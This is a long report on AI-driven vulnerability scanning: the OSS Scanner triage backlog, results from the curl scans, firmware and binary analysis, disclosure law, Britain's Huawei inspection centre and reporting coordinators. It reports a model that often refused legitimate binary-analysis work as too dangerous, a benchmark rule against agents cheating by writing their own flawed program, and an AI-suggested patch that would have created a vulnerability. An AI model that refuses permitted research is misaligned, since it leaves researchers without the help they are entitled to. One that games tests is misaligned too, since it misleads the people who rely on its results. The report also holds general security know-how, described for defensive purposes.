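Anthropic tested an early version by giving 97 findings from 48 projects to the security testers who normally check its reports. They thought 85 were good enough to send to a maintainer. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems or other findings, and one was invalid. The testers work for Anthropic, and the test covered only flaws that the model had rated critical or high, so it provides little evidence about minor findings, which can take a maintainer just as much time.

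### Why human checking sets the pace

Anthropic built OSS Scanner because its ordinary process could not keep up. In that process, a Claude model searches a project and lists each suspected flaw as a candidate. One of six outside security firms then reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real and how serious, and writes the report. Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid.

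By then, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, but only 1,862 of them had gone through the firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

The backlog is growing quickly. Anthropic had about 23,000 candidate flaws in May, according to SecurityWeek. In early October it had more than 29,000, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Over the next few weeks the models added almost 9,000 candidates, while the firms reviewed a few hundred more. At 1,000 reviews a month, the firms would need more than two and a half years to review the remaining 31,590, even if the models found no more.

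Checking is slow because a reproducer proves only that a certain input makes the program fail. The reviewer still has to work out whether an attacker could supply that input, whether the documentation already warns about it, and whether somebody has reported it before. The answers differ from project to project. A crash on a damaged settings file might be harmless in a tool people run on their own laptops but serious in a service that accepts settings from strangers.

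Duplicate reports can waste maintainers' time. One mistake can cause several different crashes, and a model that searches the same code twice may describe the same flaw in two ways. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic reported in October that maintainers had asked for and received almost 5,000 unreviewed reports. The November dashboard shows 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total fell because many of the reports duplicated the company's own findings and the company had withdrawn some others. By then, some maintainers had presumably already spent time on them.

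Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. The firms have validated more than three times as many findings as Anthropic has reported through them, though some of the difference is duplicates. Anthropic also considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more.

Checking may be easiest to automate for severe flaws. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Anthropic that engineers have little to do when a report includes a real exploit, because they can verify it right away. Reports of minor flaws rarely include a working exploit, so someone has to read and assess the explanation. An organization that reported only severe flaws with working exploits could probably do without many of its reviewers, but it would leave many minor flaws for others to find.

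### Two scans of curl

Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a program and code library that moves data across networks and has more than twenty billion installations. He has published detailed accounts of two scans done with Anthropic's models.

Stenberg accepted an offer through the Linux Foundation of access to Mythos Preview, expecting to use it himself, and signed the contract, but the access never came. Someone who already had the model offered to scan curl for him instead. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that not running it himself didn't matter much to him, since he wouldn't have had time to explore many prompts anyway. Mozilla, with more than 100 people working on the effort, benefited a great deal from running the model itself. For a small project, a good outside report may be almost as useful as access to the model.

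The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. Curl's security team spent some hours reviewing them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not list as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms.

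Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. This was too harsh a verdict to draw from one project, especially curl, which had fewer flaws left to find. Programmers had fuzzed and audited it for years, and other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. An early version of Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox. By October, Stenberg was crediting OSS Scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years", in a comment that Cornelißen quotes.

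Curl enrolled in OSS Scanner at the end of October. Early on 5 November, it received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities (one of medium severity and 44 low) and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 into curl's tracking system over several days to avoid overwhelming the team.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the scan | A third party with access to Mythos | Anthropic, through OSS Scanner |
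| Reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Accepted as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bugs | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |

In November, curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of the reported vulnerabilities, while the security firms judge 94.2% of the findings they review to be valid. The two figures measure different things. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, as with bugs in code that an attacker can't normally reach. Curl's maintainers were deciding whether each bug was a vulnerability, and they had recently raised the threshold for the lowest severity, so far-fetched cases now count as ordinary bugs.

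By the firms' standard, the November scan did well, since 41 of its 45 findings (91%) were real mistakes, five of them vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. The May scan did worse, with two out of five, though five is a tiny sample and a firm might have counted some of the documented shortcomings as real. Other projects have had similar results. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL, another encryption library, told Anthropic that 72 of the 74 reports it received were valid. Only five became CVEs, entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

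Stenberg reached much the same view in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, finding that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In this batch, 80% of the reported vulnerabilities turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% across all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

When an ordinary bug is reported as a vulnerability, the team has to examine it quickly and privately, even though it could have waited. Stenberg also found the reports much too long. A few of the suggested patches were nearly right, but most of the fixes took human work, and eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote. Many were problems that no user had run into. He welcomed the help, but thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

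The one completely wrong report was the most worrying. It recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the vulnerability it described. Curl's maintainers spotted this, but a tired volunteer with 44 other reports to read might have accepted the patch, and a maintainer who already distrusted the sender might have taken it for sabotage.

### Projects led from China or Russia

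The search works the same way wherever a project's maintainers live. Anthropic could download and build a Chinese database or a Russian compression tool without permission, as it would curl. Building might take longer if the project depended on unusual Chinese hardware, but the models can read instructions and comments in Chinese or Russian. An outsider also sees the same source code as the maintainer, so giving the maintainer access to the model loses its largest advantage over outside scanning.

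OSS Scanner is different because a core maintainer has to enrol the project. On 10 October, two days after the launch, Cornelißen found nine projects on the list: bitcoin-core, botan, homebrew, libheif, nestjs, nss, nuclei, nvm and zmap. None appears to be led from China or Russia. The list has certainly grown since then. Curl's application at the end of the month was number 1,191 in the repository, although the numbering also includes other changes and discussions.

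Anthropic's published findings cover more projects. The CVE records on its dashboard name about 40, and again none is clearly led from either country, though a few come close. A Russian programmer, Igor Sysoev, created the web server nginx, but an American company, F5, now owns it. Gitea, a program for hosting code, grew out of a project that a Chinese programmer started, and Chinese developers have helped lead it alongside others around the world.

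Another record describes a flaw in ClamAV, a virus scanner owned by the American company Cisco. The flaw is in the part that opens files in 7-Zip's own format, and that part is based on code Igor Pavlov wrote and released. The mistake may be Pavlov's or may have been introduced later. Either way, an American company has already searched code with Russian origins without needing Pavlov to take part.

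There is no clear public example yet of Anthropic scanning a project led from China or Russia, reporting a flaw and getting it fixed. This doesn't prove that Anthropic avoids such projects. It names a project only after the disclosure period for a flaw has ended, so it has named only 40 of the 680 projects that have received reports.

Anthropic's selection criteria for OSS Scanner could also leave out some projects by accident. They include usage statistics and counts of a project's stars and copies, which are easiest to get from GitHub, the American site that hosts most open-source projects. A program that is popular mainly on Gitee, a Chinese equivalent, could look less important than it is. Anthropic also usually excludes forks, which are projects that started as copies of another project's code. For example, Alibaba's web server Tengine is based on nginx. A scan of nginx will find flaws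 in the code they share, but not in the code Alibaba added. Alibaba's engineers also still have to notice each nginx fix and copy it into Tengine.

Chinese and Russian maintainers who never enrol in OSS Scanner would have to rely on Anthropic's ordinary process, in which human reviewers work through a queue. That process probably suits them better, because Anthropic designed OSS Scanner for teams that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Pavlov would have little use for 45 unchecked reports from an American company he had never dealt with. He could act much more easily on two or three confirmed flaws, each with a reproducer and a short explanation. But reviewing 7-Zip would take time from other projects in a queue of more than 31,000 candidates, so Anthropic would have to decide that software from a rival state deserves a place near the front.

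## Reaching closed-source products and firmware

Most of the routers, cameras, phones and office programs that Chinese and Russian companies sell abroad come without source code. An outsider can scan only the finished program, called a binary, or the firmware, which is the software built into a device. Outside scanning is weakest on these products, and attackers often exploit their flaws. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that 46.5% of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities come from vendors that do not release their source code.

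### What an outsider can get hold of

| Kind of code | Example | What a scanner has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Public source | openEuler, a version of Linux that Huawei started | The same code the maintainers have |
| Programs and firmware that anyone can download | Kingsoft's WPS Office, Kaspersky's antivirus programs | Machine code to copy, take apart and usually run |
| Encrypted firmware, or software locked to its hardware | DJI's drones | A device from a shop, and update files that are unreadable without a key |
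| Cloud services | Yandex Mail | Only what the service sends back to its users |

One product often belongs in several rows. A Hikvision camera runs the Linux kernel alongside closed programs that Hikvision wrote. Its owner can watch the video on a phone app, and the video may travel through Hikvision's cloud service. An outsider can read the kernel's public source code, download the app and take it apart, and study a camera bought in a shop, but needs Hikvision's permission to probe its servers.

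Open-source components can help find flaws in the closed-source products that contain them. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers testing AI agents on the firmware of real devices had the agent identify an open-source component, look for flaws in its public source code, and then check whether the device contained the faulty code and could reach it. When they simply asked the agent to find flaws in the firmware, its guesses were hard to confirm and often wrong.

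### From machine code to a confirmed flaw

A scanner first needs a copy of the firmware. Many manufacturers post updates on their websites, and a technician can sometimes read the software off a memory chip in the device. The file is usually a compressed bundle, which standard tools can unpack into individual programs. If the manufacturer encrypted it, the scanner also needs the key, which may never leave the device's processor.

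The next step is to make the machine code readable. A disassembler turns it into a list of the processor's instructions, and a decompiler turns those into something like the C programming language. Neither tool can restore the programmers' explanatory comments, which disappear when the program is built. Vendors usually also strip out the symbols, which are the names programmers gave to parts of the program, so a function originally called "check password" may come back as a number.

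*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from a Windows printing service. One function deletes an old print ticket and stores a new one. If two requests arrive at the same moment, one can free the memory that the other is about to write to, and an attacker may be able to use this to take control of the service. The decompiled code shows where the ticket is stored only as a position 80 bytes into an object. A reader has to work out what that position is for, that both requests use it, and that nothing makes one request wait for the other.

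AI models can go further and write new source code for the whole program. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model do this and then search for flaws using both the reconstruction and the original binary. The original is essential because a reconstruction may behave differently. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) compared AI reconstructions with the original programs and found that systems whose code was easier to build also strayed further from the original's behaviour. Some invented data types and constants, and a real flaw could be lost in the reconstruction. *SoK* (2026), a review of the methods, found that reconstruction also works much less well for languages other than C. However, a lot of device firmware is written in C.

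The model then looks for a path from something an attacker controls to something dangerous. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes one system, FirmAgent, that feeds malformed input to a device's software to find where outside data enters, then has AI agents trace the data from there.

Finally, someone has to show that the flaw is real. The scanner can run the program on the device itself or in an emulator, which is software that imitates the device's processor, but some firmware won't start without the exact hardware it was built for. *ReproBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents reproduce known flaws in products including Tenda routers and Dahua cameras, accepts only attacks on the real program from the real firmware. An agent gets no credit if it cheats by writing its own small program with the same mistake.

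An outsider also can't rebuild the product with the memory checks that Google uses on open-source projects. Without those checks, a memory error in a finished binary may cause no visible harm until much later, if ever. The outsider can't easily write a patch either. Anthropic offers one only where it has the source, so the maker of a closed product would get an explanation and a demonstration but would have to write the patch itself.

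### How well AI models do without source

FirmHive, a system that splits the work among many AI agents, had the best results on real device firmware from 2025. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported 1,802 vulnerabilities, about 1.5 times as many as the best earlier tools found. FirmHive's precision was 71%, so roughly three in ten reports were false alarms. A vendor that already distrusts the sender might stop reading after a few false alarms.

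Better tools for confirming flaws can remove many false alarms. Lee and colleagues tested their system, Slyp, on 20 Windows components containing 64 flawed functions, and it found all 64. Two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, found 61 and 49, and the best older tool found at most 35. Slyp also produced a working crash in 67.5% of cases, while the two coding agents produced none until the researchers gave them Slyp's tools for running and debugging the programs. The team has reported 39 previously unknown flaws to Microsoft, which paid $203,000 in rewards.

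*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Seven models searched 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, with no hint of where to look. Each model could take the code apart, run programs on a test machine and see what crashed. A separate judge replayed every reported crash on a fresh machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws at about $37 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found 56 at $175 each. Across all the experiments, 146 different flaws still worked on a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models searched. Most of these could only crash the machine or leak information, but 21 were of more dangerous kinds.

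In the main experiment, the seven models together found only 58 of the 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the same 12 parts over those nine months. Even a thorough scan of a closed product would probably leave most of its flaws for the vendor or an attacker to find later.

Microsoft publishes symbols for much of Windows, and Kim and colleagues let the models use them. Makers of cheap routers rarely publish theirs. Without symbols, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws, and without the disassembler it found 67% fewer. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the percentages are rough. But few programs have had as much expert attention as the Windows kernel. A Tenda router's firmware is smaller and probably has easier flaws left in it.

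Spence and colleagues tested only the ability to work out what a binary does, which comes before finding flaws in it. Their experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and turned them into 262 binaries, many with strong protection against analysis. With public safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the binaries it could be graded on, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3%, but it often refused the work as too dangerous, and only 181 of its 262 runs produced a result. With safeguards off and four attempts at each binary, it solved 99.2% at least once. A laboratory scanning with its own unrestricted model would therefore do much better than an outside researcher using the public one.

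Software protection that stops one model may have little effect on another. On otherwise identical binaries, it cut Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10. Protected programs have to unlock their code to run, so a patient analyst can capture the readable version at that point. But if a drone decrypts its firmware inside a sealed chip, someone may have to attack the chip before a model can read the code.

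Familiar code makes the work much easier. When Spence and colleagues lightly modified a well-known open-source compression program, two models solved every version of it for about $2 to $3 each. A private program that did a similar job cost ten times as much, and the models still failed on some versions. Familiarity should help with the open-source parts of routers and cameras.

No published study appears to compare the same compiled products with and without their source. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) comes closest, reporting a test on web applications by the security company XBOW. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6 when both could only attack the running site, and 55% fewer when both could also read the source. But removing access to the running site hurt the results more than removing the source, even though every flaw in the test was visible in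 the code. XBOW has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells tests of running sites, but the finding is plausible. Someone scanning a camera's firmware may likewise find more flaws with a real camera and no source than with the source and no camera.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware flaws that gave full control of smartphones. They did not name the vendors or say how many flaws there were, because none had yet been publicly fixed.

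Google's Project Zero publishes a list of the flaws it reports to vendors. As of 3 November, the 2026 list included more than 40 reports to Apple and others to Samsung, Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle, though it doesn't show which flaws an AI model found. No vendor on the list is based in China or Russia. The nearest is Imagination, a British graphics-chip designer bought in 2017 by a fund backed by Chinese state money. Google's researchers can clearly find flaws without a vendor's source code, and in 2026 they mostly did so in products from friendly countries.

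### Permission and the law

Anthropic's disclosure policy requires "appropriate authorization" for work on closed-source software but does not define it. In April, Carlini and colleagues worked offline and followed each vendor's bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under set rules. If that counts as appropriate authorization, Anthropic could already study some products from rival states, since DJI and Yandex both run such programmes. It would have to ask other vendors for permission. A small router company with no bounty programme or security team may never answer an unexpected request from an American AI developer, and its customers probably need the scan more than DJI's do.

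Other finders have looser rules. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers commercial software and has no such condition, although the methods it lists focus on open-source projects and products that OpenAI uses. Project Zero has studied closed products for years without asking the vendors first. Anthropic could therefore widen its policy, though doing so would carry some legal risk.

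Part of that risk comes from licences. Many forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions from its finished form, and an American appeals court enforced such a ban in *Bowers v. Baystate* in 2003. A Chinese camera maker could sue on the same ground, but suing would reveal the flaw to its customers. European law is somewhat more permissive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors in it, though the licence can set conditions.

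Encrypted firmware raises a separate problem because US copyright law forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and firmware is a copyrighted work. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. The Librarian first exempted good-faith security research in 2015 and last renewed the exemption in October 2024, for three years. It now applies to any computer program, as long as the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device or has the system owner's permission. The researcher must also take care to avoid harming the public and use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer.

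A DJI drone bought from an American shop would meet the first condition. It is less clear that the wording covers decrypting a downloaded update on a laboratory's servers without buying the drone, so a careful laboratory would buy one. The exemption doesn't allow anyone to distribute tools for breaking the lock, or protect them from claims under other laws, such as breach of a licence.

Cloud services are harder still, because the vendor owns the machines. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main American anti-hacking law, but that policy does not prevent private lawsuits or bind Russian prosecutors. An outsider can study the Yandex Mail app on a phone it owns, but should test the servers only where Yandex's bounty rules invite it.

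### Britain's look inside Huawei

A vendor can remove most of these obstacles by agreeing to show its source code. The main precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei, a Chinese company, wanted to sell equipment to British telephone and broadband networks, and the British government wanted to control the risk.

Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff had to pass the same security vetting as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 it had an oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

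The centre could read Huawei's source code and build copies of the networks in which British companies used its equipment. Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code. The government's experts decided which products mattered. In 2018 the centre had 38 staff and completed 39 product evaluations.

The early verdicts were favourable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had done its part in assuring the government that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board lowered this to "limited assurance", and its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found no material progress. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British network operators during 2018, including default passwords and other basic mistakes. Some serious flaws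 from earlier versions remained in newer ones. Officials blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

The board's most awkward finding was that the centre's staff could read Huawei's source code but couldn't show that it was the code running in British networks. They tried to build products from the source and match the results to what Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too untidy. Some of its build machines still held leftovers from earlier builds. When source code can't be matched to the shipped product, a vendor could hide something in the product, and even with an honest vendor, a flaw fixed in one version might survive in another.

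Huawei responded with a plan to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget" and asked for details. The board's 2020 report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest. The report again offered only limited assurance, though the centre's skills had improved (Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*).

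The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reported more mixed results. During 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. It had also rewritten some badly made code in its broadband equipment, which the centre then rechecked, and supplied source code for eight builds that the centre could match to the shipped software. But the board still saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software. American sanctions had slowed the centre's work, and Huawei had moved the centre into a separate company to keep it running.

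Ten years of inspection therefore got Huawei to fix a great many flaws, but not to stop introducing them. This is disappointing for a government deciding whether to trust a supplier, but fairly good if the only goal is to make users safer, as long as the inspections continue with every new release.

### Whether an AI version could work

An AI model could do much of the Banbury centre's work faster. The centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product every two years, while a model could scan every release. It could also compare the shipped binary with the source and flag code that seemed to appear in only one of them. This would make differences between the two less dangerous, though it would not fix an untidy build process.

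The harder problem is where to run the AI. At Banbury the main secret to protect was Huawei's source code, and both the British government and Huawei's headquarters could approve the building. AI would add a second secret, the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would not install Mythos in a building owned by a Chinese company, and Huawei would be just as reluctant to send its source code to an American data centre. Huawei's reluctance is also the main objection to hosted scanning.

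An open-weight model would get around this, since its weights are already public. The inspectors could run it on machines with no internet connection, and a Chinese vendor could choose a Chinese model. But the search would be weaker. In the Windows kernel test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 flaws and GPT-6 Sol found 116, although DeepSeek was the cheapest of the seven models at $11 a flaw. Access to the source would make up some of the difference. As a compromise, the open model could read the source in the sealed room while an American laboratory scanned the shipped product from outside with its best model.

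Getting a vendor to agree to inspection is probably the biggest difficulty. Huawei accepted it because it wanted to sell to British networks, and the government could advise those networks to stop buying. Huawei even accepted that an arm of a spy agency would learn of its unfixed flaws. An AI developer has no such leverage over a router company, so an AI version of this inspection would need the support of a large customer or a regulator.

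Letting foreigners review its source code may also help a vendor less than it hopes. Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments and customers could review its source code, but the United States still banned sales of its products in 2024. Source code can show what a product does today, but American officials also worried about what Moscow might order the company to do later. Other vendors that know this have little reason to build secure rooms for foreign inspectors, but they can still read a report about their router from someone who bought one in a shop.

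## Who runs the scans and carries the reports

Anyone who buys a Chinese router can look for flaws in it, but the maker will take a report more seriously from some senders than from others. An AI developer, another software company, an open-source foundation, a national agency or an international body could run the scan. One organisation could also run the scan while another carries the report to the vendor.

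An ideal operator would have the strongest model available, because a weaker one leaves flaws for better-equipped attackers to find. It would also be able to get the code lawfully and pay for triage, which now takes longer than the search. Vendors in rival states would believe its reports, and its own government could not demand the findings before the flaws were fixed. These last two conditions are closely linked, since a vendor that expects Washington to read about a flaw first has good reason to distrust whoever found it.

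### Companies that already look for flaws

Anthropic has one of the strongest models and pays outside firms for triage, though those firms have a long backlog. It would have more trouble getting vendors to believe it. Hikvision, for example, might wonder why a company that refuses to sell to it was offering free help.

Anthropic also can't promise to keep its findings from Washington. The main federal programme for sharing such flaws relies on "voluntary collaboration", according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), but a court could still order Anthropic to hand over its files. The company works with the US government on widening access to Mythos. It has also committed to giving federal officials early access to some of its threat intelligence, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Threat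 intelligence is mostly about attackers rather than software flaws, but the arrangement might still worry a Chinese vendor.

Google also has strong models and a longer record than Anthropic. Its Project Zero team has reported flaws in competitors' products since 2014, under published deadlines that also apply to Google's own products. A vendor can look up that record before deciding whether to trust a report. But American courts can order either company to hand over its files just as easily.

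Vendors may take reports more seriously from a company in a third country. In September 2024 the Japanese security firm Trend Micro discovered that attackers were using an unknown flaw in 7-Zip against organisations in Ukraine. It told Igor Pavlov, 7-Zip's Russian developer, who released a fixed version at the end of November. Trend Micro thought the attackers were probably Russian criminals. This is only one case, and evidence of a live attack is unusually hard to ignore. Trend Micro would also have to rent the strongest AI models from an American developer, which could cut off its access.

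### Open-source foundations

A foundation that hosts open-source projects already has their trust. Alpha-Omega, a fund within the Linux Foundation that pays for security work, handled Anthropic's offer of Mythos to open-source maintainers. Stenberg was offered the model for curl through Alpha-Omega, and later a report from a scan someone else had run. Alpha-Omega's *Focusing on the Most Critical OSS Projects* lists the fund's backers, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other American-owned companies.

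People working with Alpha-Omega also used Mythos to scan two projects at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts hundreds of projects. Apache's security staff found the reports specific and detailed enough to be useful. They were also receiving more and more AI-written reports from strangers, many unhelpful, and decided that Apache should run such scans itself.

The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how the foundation scanned its projects' code. The staff first asked interested projects to write threat models. Seventy-five project committees, with more than 180 code repositories, described which parts of their software mattered most, what it trusted by design, and which risks it left to whoever installed it. The security team checked each description against the code. Over three days in August 2026, Apache then scanned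 230 repositories with Claude Mythos 5, using Anthropic's harness unchanged and a few simple prompts. Scans with a checked threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because Claude did less work rediscovering decisions the project had already made.

Sensitive findings went to each project's private mailing list, with draft patches. Apache ranked findings by how soon a maintainer should deal with them, given how people use the software, so a severe flaw in code that nobody reaches could wait. It reports few false alarms and some critical flaws but gives no count of either, and projects were still working on the fixes when it published. It is therefore hard to tell how much safer the software has become.

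Several Apache projects began at Chinese companies, including the database Doris at Baidu and the messaging system RocketMQ at Alibaba. Apache doesn't list the projects it scanned, so these may not be among them, but the arrangement would suit their maintainers well, since they could get findings from one of Anthropic's best models through colleagues they already know, without buying access. Some of those maintainers probably work for companies that Anthropic bars as customers, and they would learn of unfixed flaws in software that American companies also run. Apache already takes that risk whenever anyone reports a flaw in such a project.

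Foundations depend on donors for both the AI model and the staff. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security groups within the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to Apache. A month earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies.

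Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, is larger, at $35 million, but consists of credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic plans to start with a few large grants to organisations that help open-source maintainers. Recipients can use the credits to patch flaws in popular projects, to automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or to try designs that resist whole classes of attack.

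A foundation can't use credits to pay people to check reports. At Claude Opus 5's cost per flaw in the Windows kernel test, $35 million would pay for finding 200,000 flaws, far more than Anthropic's triage firms could review. AI can do part of the checking, but the foundation would still need cash for the rest. The fund also doesn't help closed-source products, so a Chinese router maker could benefit only through the open-source components it uses.

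### Akrites and Gold Eagle

When many operators scan the same software, its maintainers have to sort through duplicate reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five industry groups promised that summer to help open-source projects cope.

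Akrites aims to be a single confidential channel for reports about critical open-source software. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it on 25 June with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Ericsson of Sweden and Vodafone of Britain also joined, but no Chinese or Russian company did. Each member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and it expected to open its platform to automated reports in September.

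Perron (2026), who directs the Akrites response team, told a security mailing list that the team would normally confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before telling a project anything. This would suit small projects like 7-Zip. If nobody maintains an important package, Akrites will fix it itself.

Neither the launch announcement nor the founders' open letter mentions vendors in rival states. A Chinese-led open-source project could presumably qualify for help, but the closed firmware in a Chinese router could not. Akrites promises to coordinate with governments and to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike. Maintainers of a Chinese-led project might therefore worry about who hears of a flaw early, and they will want to know whether Chinese banks get advance notice if American banks do.

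Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. It collects reports, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get the most important flaws fixed. President Trump ordered it in June, and the White House (2026) launched it on 14 July with the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order also gave the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, a part in forming the clearinghouse (Mayer Brown, 2026).

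The White House wants Gold Eagle to protect "our nation's software and networks" and does not mention foreign vendors. Gold Eagle might still accept a report about a Hikvision camera if American power companies used it. But Hikvision would be taking advice from a programme that the American military helps to run, and Gold Eagle can't offer it sales in return, as Britain could with Huawei. People who find flaws don't have to use Gold Eagle. CISA tells them to keep sending ordinary reports through its existing disclosure platform, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

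Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive also doubted that Gold Eagle had the staff or the trust it needed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract hackers. She added that the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers and vendors that older coordinators had built over decades.

In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make the best argument for a government role. American agencies have classified intelligence about what attackers are after, so they can see which flaws matter most in a way that AI developers can't. That helps them decide which flaws American hospitals should patch first, but it makes them poor messengers to a company in Hangzhou, which would wonder what else they knew and how they had learned it.

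### How coordinators deal with distrust

A coordinator can help when the finder and the vendor have no reason to trust each other. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of the work is routine. Bean (2026), who leads a team that does this work for CISA, writes in *Insights into the CVD Process* that an analyst checks whether anyone has already reported the flaw, opens a case and puts the two sides in touch. On CERT/CC's platform, everyone in a case can read the original report, so the vendor doesn't have to rely on the coordinator's summary.

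A vendor can also verify a message from a coordinator it knows more easily than an email from a stranger. If the vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC will press for an answer and then plan to publish anyway, according to its *Reporter FAQ*. A vendor may resent CERT/CC's publication deadline, but it would probably resent one from an American competitor more.

CERT/CC relies heavily on American federal money. CISA used a disclosure platform hosted by CERT/CC from 2020 until 17 September 2026, when it switched to one it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to handle a report has had to use the new platform. People can still contact CERT/CC through the old one, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Someone who finds a flaw in a Chinese product might prefer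 the old platform, because a university centre would receive the report first instead of a government agency.

Other countries have their own coordinators. JPCERT/CC, an independent organisation in Tokyo, handles reports about Japanese products and has long worked with its Chinese and South Korean counterparts. In the European Union, national response teams handle most cases. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports them and runs a public database of flaws.

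European coordinators also have some legal leverage. Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September, as TNW (2026) noted in advance. Companies that sell digital products in the EU, wherever they are based, must report flaws that attackers are actively using. The duty doesn't cover flaws that only friendly researchers have found by scanning, but a Chinese camera maker with European customers still has a reason to stay on good terms with European authorities.

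China's national team, CNCERT/CC, can reach Chinese vendors that ignore everyone else, though its record is mixed. In September 2010 Dillon Beresford, an American researcher, reported a flaw in KingView, a Chinese program for monitoring industrial machinery, to its maker and to CNCERT/CC. He got no reply and published a working attack in January 2011. CNCERT/CC then admitted it had missed his report.

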